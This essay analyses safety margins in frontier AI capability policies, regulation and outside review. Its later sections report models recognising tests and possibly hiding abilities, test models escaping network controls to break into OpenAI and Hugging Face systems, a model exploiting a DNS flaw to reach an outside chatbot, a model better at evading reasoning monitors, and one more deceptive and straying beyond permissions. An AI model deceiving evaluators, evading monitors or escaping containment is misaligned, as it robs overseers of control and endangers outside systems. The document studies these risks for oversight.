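No instrument continuously measures an AI model's dangerous abilities the way a thermometer measures a vessel's temperature, so developers have to set the model tasks and judge its abilities from the results. Anthropic (2023) explained in the first version of its policy that this testing is slow and that developers train models in discrete sizes. A model may therefore be safely below a threshold at one test and well above it at the next.

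A test can also miss an ability the model already has. Elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, is often incomplete. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse them during the test and score badly on tasks it could do. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's abilities.

A model can also improve after the test, through better prompts, new tools or cheap extra training. The 2023 policy allowed for part of this by counting any ability that the best known techniques could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this covers a thief who spends just under $1 million, but not one who spends $5 million or uses a technique invented after the test.

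Some models also recognise that they are being tested. In 2023 Anthropic warned that a future model with goals its developers did not intend might conceal its abilities. METR found in 2025 that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes mentioned that it was being tested, and occasionally named METR. OpenAI found more signs of this than before in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its safety report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A low score is harder to trust when a model recognises the test, although recognising it does not show that the model is hiding an ability.

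Weak elicitation and concealment make a model look less capable than it is, and later improvements make it more capable than the test showed. All three bias the result low, like the flow meters that read low at Byron, so repeating the same test will not remove the error.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and set a numerical buffer, measured in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computing needed to train the same model without improvements in training technique. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, a model trained with 100 units of computing counts as having used 200.

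The company promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from extra training and tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

Suppose the level of concern is 600 units, so the trigger is at 100. A model at 99 passes its test and training continues. By the next test, at 4 × 99 = 396, the model is past the trigger and training stops. The model is still below 600, but only by a factor of about 1.5, because it crossed most of the buffer between tests.

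That factor of 1.5 has to cover everything else that could go wrong. The calculation is the same as for stopping distance, but with ratios instead of degrees, so the errors multiply. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests, which uses up part of that factor. The table shows how weak elicitation affects the rest, assuming that every test understates the model's capabilities by the same factor.

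| How the test makes the model look | Highest true level that can pass | True level at the next test | Compared with the level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as it is | Just under 100 | Just under 400 | Two-thirds of it |
| 1.5 times weaker | Just under 150 | Just under 600 | About equal |
| 2 times weaker | Just under 200 | Just under 800 | A third above |
| 3 times weaker | Just under 300 | Just under 1,200 | Double |

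More frequent tests would have helped a lot. With a test at every doubling, the model at 99 would next have been tested at 198, which leaves a factor of 3. The policy mentioned more frequent testing as a possibility for more dangerous levels.

After a trigger, Anthropic had to switch on the next level's safeguards before continuing training. If they were not ready, it had to pause training until it had either put them in place or shown that the test was too cautious and written a better one. If the model turned out to have already passed the level of concern, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

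The weak point was the size of the sixfold buffer. To know that a test triggers at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, someone has to predict what a model with six times as much effective compute will be able to do.

### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic could not make that prediction with confidence. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy, and its page of policy updates still lists the shortcomings it found (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The latest round of tests had finished three days late.

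Anthropic judged that each of these posed minimal risk, partly because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. That was probably right for 2024 models, but the buffer was too small to allow for much error. If the true buffer had been threefold, the level of concern in the example would have been 300, and a model at 99 would have passed it long before its next test at 396.

The revised policy lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush the elicitation. Careful tests twice a year may well be better than hurried ones every quarter, but the longer interval uses more of the margin because the model can improve more between tests. If better techniques improve a model every three months by as much as a 20% increase in effective compute would, the improvement over six months is equivalent to a 44% increase, nearly all of the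 50% that a factor of 1.5 allows.

By the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was asking whether a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold. It fully assessed a model that had at least four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. It then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. Otherwise, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

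Like a guard band, this default treats an uncertain reading as a bad one, and developers can apply it without knowing the size of the buffer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its next level of safeguards, known as ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's answers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

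Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers the security had to withstand. The previous text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and no company can easily defend itself against its own expert staff. But the timing is a little like that of NASA's shuttle waivers, because in both cases the organisation relaxed a requirement shortly before it had to meet it.

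### The zone of ambiguity

By early 2026 Anthropic often couldn't tell which side of a threshold its models were on. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained a new version of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

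Tests of AI research ability had a similar problem. Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

On 24 February Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It still has thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a report that estimates the risk from its models and describes any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review these reports in some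 circumstances, though this requirement did not yet apply to the models Anthropic had at the time.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, up to version 3.3 in May 2026. The 2023 policy made pausing an obligation, while version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its ambiguous results weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models. It cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have met its old commitments by defining the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat their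 purpose.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's rating after the policy's 2024 revision because it thought the revision replaced precise commitments with vaguer ones. In February 2026 Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The accepted damage to the shuttle's seals grew in this way.

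The ambiguity alone doesn't justify the change, because the 2025 policy already treated a model as having crossed the threshold when there was doubt. If anything, slower and less certain tests are a reason for a larger buffer. The third reason is much stronger. If a company can't put the next set of safeguards in place, a rule requiring them forces it to stop indefinitely while competitors continue. Whether that would make the world safer depends on what the competitors do, and Anthropic may be right that it would achieve little by stopping alone. But the change also prevents readers of the policy from working out in advance what result would make the company stop.

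### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold below each one. A model that reaches this threshold in testing may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, and the company sped up its work on safeguards.

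The 2024 version of DeepMind's framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute. A model just below the alert threshold could therefore be almost six times past it by the next test, so a sixfold buffer would have left no margin for other errors. DeepMind did not commit to a specific buffer size. It has said it may lower the alert threshold or test more often if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

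OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the capability levels High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches High before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

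| Policy | What sets off action | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test designed to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level | Adds the next safeguards or pauses training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Failure to show that the model is far enough below a threshold | Treats the model as having crossed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its own assessment of overall risk, published every three to six months | Explains the risk and any gap in safeguards, and may pause |
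| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert threshold below the critical level | Prepares safeguards before the critical level |
| OpenAI | A model reaches High or Critical | At High, holds back release; at Critical, also adds safeguards during development |

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, unreleased OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A rule that only restricted release would therefore have had no effect on it.

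According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company then immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted the jobs as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

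A second reason for caution was a forthcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It applied its strictest security to work on the model without waiting to be certain. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused on 18 August because they did not meet the new standard.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators report that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

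The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when a model training on search tasks found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it 3 minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they should have stopped it about two hours sooner.

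OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the escape to a configuration error. After finding the cause, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, so that one faulty setting would no longer be enough to allow an escape.

### A 35-second halt

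OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a monitor flags a job, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks the model for output, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and refuse if it doesn't. The delay occurs because these computers store recent permissions for a short time, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

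If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers reject every request from the jobs it covers, which include all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. The system also works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program.

The 35 seconds begins only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In September the slow part was that decision, or at least the two and a half hours before the job ended. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If detection took 15 minutes, as it did in September, detection and shutdown would together take about 16 minutes.

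An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, could still do a lot in that time. If it took one action every 5 seconds, it would take 180 actions before the monitoring detected a problem and another 7 before its output stopped. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, and at that rate they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds between detection and stopping. Containing large groups of agents therefore has to depend mainly on isolating them from the internet.

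Detection could also fail altogether. Some of the monitoring reads the model's written reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. The safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors.

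OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026 after planning to release it in October. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its permissions.

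OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions, which is good evidence that its safety rules have some force. The shelved model and the restrictions on Astra are the most encouraging cases, because the company acted on test results before anything had gone wrong. The July and September pauses are weaker evidence of a working margin, since both began after a model had already got out. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run, so that the decision comes before the danger arises.

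Anthropic did not pause in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, and that it did not need one as long as the measures in its 186-page risk report held. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to compare its models with a trigger fixed in advance, but under the current policy outsiders have to judge the argument in the report.

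### Margins measured in time

METR's time horizons are more useful than a ratio of effective compute for estimating how many months a developer has left, since the ratio doesn't show this. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (METR, 2025) used this measure to argue that GPT-5 was a reasonable margin short of being able to greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy itself outside its developer's control, or sabotage its developer's work. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes, and thought a model would need to handle far longer tasks to be dangerous in these ways. Three months later, it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes,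 with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR's argument is fairly strong because it works even with an imprecise measurement, as long as the result is far enough from the dangerous level. But it depends on the model having performed as well as it could. METR therefore looked for signs in GPT-5's reasoning that it was deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI how it had trained the model.

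If time horizons grow at a steady rate, the time before a model reaches a given level is

months left = doubling time × log₂(level of concern / present level)

In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so it would close in about 14 months at the older rate and 7 at the newer one.

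| Gap to the level of concern | Months left, doubling every 7 months | Months left, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 14 | 7.2 |
| 6 times | 18 | 9.3 |
| 10 times | 23 | 12 |

Suppose a developer tests every six months, needs two months to finish a test and needs five more to build the safeguards. In the worst case, the safeguards are ready 13 months after the last test that the model passed. If time horizons double every seven months, the older rate, a fourfold gap lasts 14 months, which is just enough. If they double every 3.6 months, the newer rate, it lasts about seven months, which is nearly six months too short. The six months between tests also matter more at the newer rate, because a time horizon grows 3.2 times in that period instead of 1.8 times.

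Measurement error can be as large as the gap between a model's measured capability and the threshold. The top of GPT-5's confidence interval is about four times the bottom, a difference of two doublings. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the estimate of when a model would reach the dangerous level could be off by 14 months, even if everyone agreed on what that level was. A cautious developer would measure the gap from the top of the interval.

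The two doubling times also come from different sets of tasks. METR's 2026 figures include new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Part of the difference between 27 hours and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes may come from the change of tasks rather than from progress. METR needed harder tasks because models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. When a model completes nearly everything in a test, the result gives only a minimum for its ability.

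Most of the tasks in both sets involve software, so they give some indication of how soon a model might automate AI research but are a poor guide to how soon it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers have no comparable doubling time for the biological weapons threshold, so they cannot convert their margin into months.

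## Margin requirements in AI law and outside review

Since August 2026, a European regulator has been able to question the safety margins that AI developers choose. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have such margins but doesn't set their size. The main American state laws require developers only to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### The European margin clause

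Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, a developer normally defines tiers for each serious risk, such as loss of control over a model. A tier works much like a capability threshold. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.

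The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, and must apply a safety margin in doing so. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

| What the margin must allow for | The Code's examples | A similar problem on a heated vessel |
|---|---|---|
| The sources of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | The temperature keeps climbing after the reading |
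| The assessment | Tests don't bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments have been inaccurate before | The thermometer reads low |
| The safeguards | Someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them | The automatic cut-off fails |

The risk of safeguards failing requires a different kind of margin from the other risks. Once a model has passed a threshold, people are safe only while the safeguards work, so the margin has to be in the safeguards. For example, a developer might add a second filter to block dangerous answers if someone gets past the first.

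The mention of past accuracy is useful because outsiders can calculate it. Suppose a developer's last five models each proved, within six months, to be between 10% and 60% more capable than its tests had shown. A 20% allowance for the sixth model would then need a very good explanation. The developer also can't use the allowance to excuse weak testing. The Code requires elicitation that matches what likely misusers could manage, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

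The Code gives no minimum size for the margin and no method for calculating it. It lets developers estimate risk in words such as "moderate", so a margin could be just a statement that the risk is comfortably below "high". By contrast, NASA's engineers start from a published minimum safety factor, and US fishery councils may not accept more than a 50% chance of overfishing.

### Stopping, reporting and updating

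Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going further, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

The duty to look ahead could work as a trigger, but the Code doesn't define "soon". The term would have to cover at least the time the developer needs to respond. If new safeguards take three months to build, a developer that looks only one month ahead will start two months late.

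Measure 7.2 requires developers to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision to proceed, give details of the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office should receive it by the time the model goes on the market. The office may allow a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, but the developer must then immediately send an interim report that includes a description of the margins.

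The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its justification, such as a listed condition coming true, a serious incident, or a new tool that makes the model more capable (Measure 7.6). For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model will replace the current one within a month. AI capabilities could advance considerably in six months at the pace METR now estimates.

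Measure 4.2 also covers development, but these reporting duties begin only when a model goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore never receive a report on the margin for an unreleased research model, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

The public will usually see less than the AI Office. Developers publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary for the EU and its published framework for California. A developer can therefore give the AI Office a detailed margin that nobody else can check.

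### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can do

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the original list included no Chinese companies, TechInformed reported. Companies that don't sign have no direct duty under the Code to state a margin, but they must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, which requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce the risks.

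The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. The AI Office can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. In September, a spokesman said the Commission can withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

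The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, explains that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

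If a company has signed the Code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows it. The Commission could object fairly easily if a Model Report left out the margin. A thin margin would be harder to challenge, because the AI Office would need technical staff to show that it wasn't "appropriate". When the experts who led the drafting of the chapter finished in 2025, they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

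### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law doesn't penalise a developer for failing to meet a standard shared with other companies.

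New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit is an improvement, but an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can't check whether the company keeps a safety margin if the framework doesn't set one.

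Fining companies only for breaking their own promises also encourages them to promise less. A developer risks much less by promising to "take appropriate measures" than by promising to stop at a fixed test score, because it could be fined for continuing past that score.

The federal government relies on voluntary promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House in September 2026 on a plan that includes independent audits and internal controls.

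### What companies' frameworks commit them to

Because the state laws rely on companies' frameworks, it matters how specific those frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%.

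Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk it is prepared to accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Without a stated tolerance, a company has no limit from which to measure its safety margin. The researchers add that a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company later weakens its standards.

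Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to competitors. If every company accepts slightly more risk than the last, all of them could lose their margins while each appears no worse than the rest.

The scores reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The researchers used judgement in scoring and focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. Some scores are probably out of date, since Anthropic, for example, has replaced its framework. Still, the finding on risk tolerance is hard to dismiss because it holds for all 12 companies.

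### A proposal for common thresholds

If each company defines its own limits, outsiders can't compare their margins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed minimum thresholds that every company could share, though each could set stricter ones.

The thresholds for cyberattacks rely on a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model crosses the lowest threshold if its success rate is clearly above zero with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. No model released before 2026 completed the whole attack. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High level and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy,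 which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

The proposed rule is less cautious than it looks. A model crosses the threshold when the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. With the type of interval the researchers chose, a single success is enough, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row.

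Performance on the test improved by up to 59% when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails with 100 million tokens might therefore succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

Anterola and colleagues also tried to express the danger as expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year times each attack's chance of success times the damage if it succeeds. They estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

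That percentage is very uncertain. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, the safe level of access ranges from about 0.7% to 7%, even if everything else is right. The researchers describe most of their other inputs as illustrative assumptions, and they ignored the ways AI helps defenders. The $1 billion limit comes from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small incidents.

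### Why there is no biological threshold

The researchers concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a threshold. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and an attacker generally has to complete all of them. Models already do very well on tests of planning. The largest remaining barriers are physical work and practical skill, which existing tests measure poorly. A model could therefore improve a lot at planning without making a successful attack much more likely, although automated laboratories may be lowering these other barriers.

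There is also almost nothing to check an estimate against. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can compare predicted success rates with real ones. Existing tests are too easy for current models, cover only part of an attack, or have not been confirmed by other groups.

In its trials of how much its models help people, Anthropic set a warning level of 2, meaning that people working with the model would score twice as well as people without it. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, leaving Opus 4.5 a margin of only 0.03. The trials were small and the scores had no confidence intervals, so that margin could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. This could mean that the newer model was less capable, that the trial was too noisy to tell, or that the model recognised the trial and underperformed.

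For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could all accept this under their existing policies, according to the researchers. But if a developer waits until it has measured three months of such progress, AI will already have advanced as much as it normally would in 15 months. Developers would need an earlier trigger to have any margin.

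### Assessors inside the companies

An outsider can check a margin only with good access to the model. Under the Code, developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model unless it is comparably safe to an earlier one or they can't find such evaluators after a reasonable effort. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what evaluators should be able to examine, including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. When evaluators study a model after release, the Code normally allows the developer to delay their findings for no more than 30 business days.

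Anthropic is one of two companies that now let assessors work inside them. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

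OpenAI described its own arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but an examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to act, while METR can only advise and publish. Publishing is still valuable because it can inform people who would otherwise not hear about a risk, such as Challenger's astronauts and several senior managers, who never heard what the engineers knew about the seals. But it helps only if the redactions leave in the figures readers need to judge the margin.

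### A margin that an outsider could check

A developer would have to publish seven things to let outsiders check its margin. One is a drawdown rule, which sets out when the developer may use its buffer, what happens when it does, and how it rebuilds the buffer. The table gives all seven for an invented model called Heron.

| What to state | For Heron | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
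| Quantity | The length of hacking task, in skilled-human hours, that Heron completes half the time. The latest result is 8 hours | Repeat the test with the same tasks and budget |
| Limit | 80 hours. Above this, the developer's own rule requires stronger safeguards | Read the reasons, and see whether the figure changed after a test |
| Uncertainty | The true figure may be twice the result: 1.6 times for chance, and 1.25 times for weak elicitation | Compare earlier results with what people later got those models to do |
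| Speed of change | It doubles every 3 months at the fastest | Compare with the developer's recent models |
| Response time | 6 months: 2 between tests, 1 to finish a test and 3 to install safeguards | Time a rehearsal |
| Authority to stop | The head of safety, whom only the board can overrule | Look at what happened the last time |
| Drawdown rule | Above the trigger, training may continue but wider release stops. Release resumes when outsiders have tested the new safeguards | Compare the dates of tests and releases |

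An outsider can then calculate the trigger. At the fastest rate, Heron's ability could double twice in six months, which is a factor of 4. The true figure may also be twice the test result. The highest result at which the developer can safely wait for the next test is therefore

80 / (2 × 4) = 10 hours

Heron's result is 8 hours, so the developer may wait. In the worst case, Heron can actually handle 16-hour tasks and will reach 64 hours by the time new safeguards are ready. But Heron could score nearly 13 hours on the next test, in two months, so the developer should already be planning the safeguards.

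Readers who disagree with one figure can also use the statement to work out the consequences. If the safeguards are likely to take five months to install, the response time is eight months and the trigger falls to about 6.3 hours, which Heron would already have passed. A reader who thinks the limit should be 40 hours gets a trigger of 5 hours, which Heron would also have passed. Readers could not do these calculations if the developer had written only that Heron was "well below" the dangerous level.

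A bank can rebuild its buffer by keeping its profits, but an AI developer can't rebuild one by waiting, because a model such as Heron won't become less capable over time. The developer can restore the buffer only by restricting the model or by installing safeguards that justify a higher limit. The drawdown rule therefore has to stop the developer from raising the limit after a bad result without adding such safeguards.

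### Numbers or judgement

A fixed number makes it harder for people to redefine an acceptable result after seeing it, as NASA's managers did with the damaged seals, and gives regulators something definite to enforce. But there are also strong arguments for leaving margins to judgement. Siméon Campos, who worked on the study of 12 frameworks, notes in *The EU Code of Practice* that the Code focuses on outcomes, which leaves room for new methods. A number written into a rule in 2025 might refer to a test that every model now passes.

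Another argument is that developers have few failures to learn from. Engineers can break beams to learn how strong they are, but nobody can run real biological attacks to find out how much help from an AI model is too much. Any numerical margin for that risk would be partly a guess. But a guessed number can still preserve a margin for decades, as the unexplained 2% allowance for reactor power did.

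Adversaries are a bigger problem for numerical margins because attackers, unlike the wind on a bridge, search for weaknesses. Suppose a filter stops 999 of 1,000 test attacks. If attackers find the one that works and share it, the failure rate for anyone who uses it rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. A margin calculated from the 0.1% would be useless. A developer facing such attackers gains more from measuring how quickly it can detect and block a new attack.

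People also disagree about where the limits should be. Measurement can't settle whether $1 billion of damage is too much in a single incident, or in a year, because that depends on what people are willing to accept and on who would suffer the harm. Developers and regulators have to use judgement, but they can write down the limit and their reasons before the test results arrive.

Regulators could therefore start by setting numbers that don't depend on knowing where the danger begins. The AI Office could set a maximum time between tests and a maximum time to stop a model, and require developers to rehearse stopping it. It could refuse any margin shorter than the developer's own response time. For cyberattacks and AI research, it could add numerical triggers as the tests improve. For biological weapons, developers will have to rely on judgement for now, but the AI Office can at least require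 them to treat an unclear result as a bad one.
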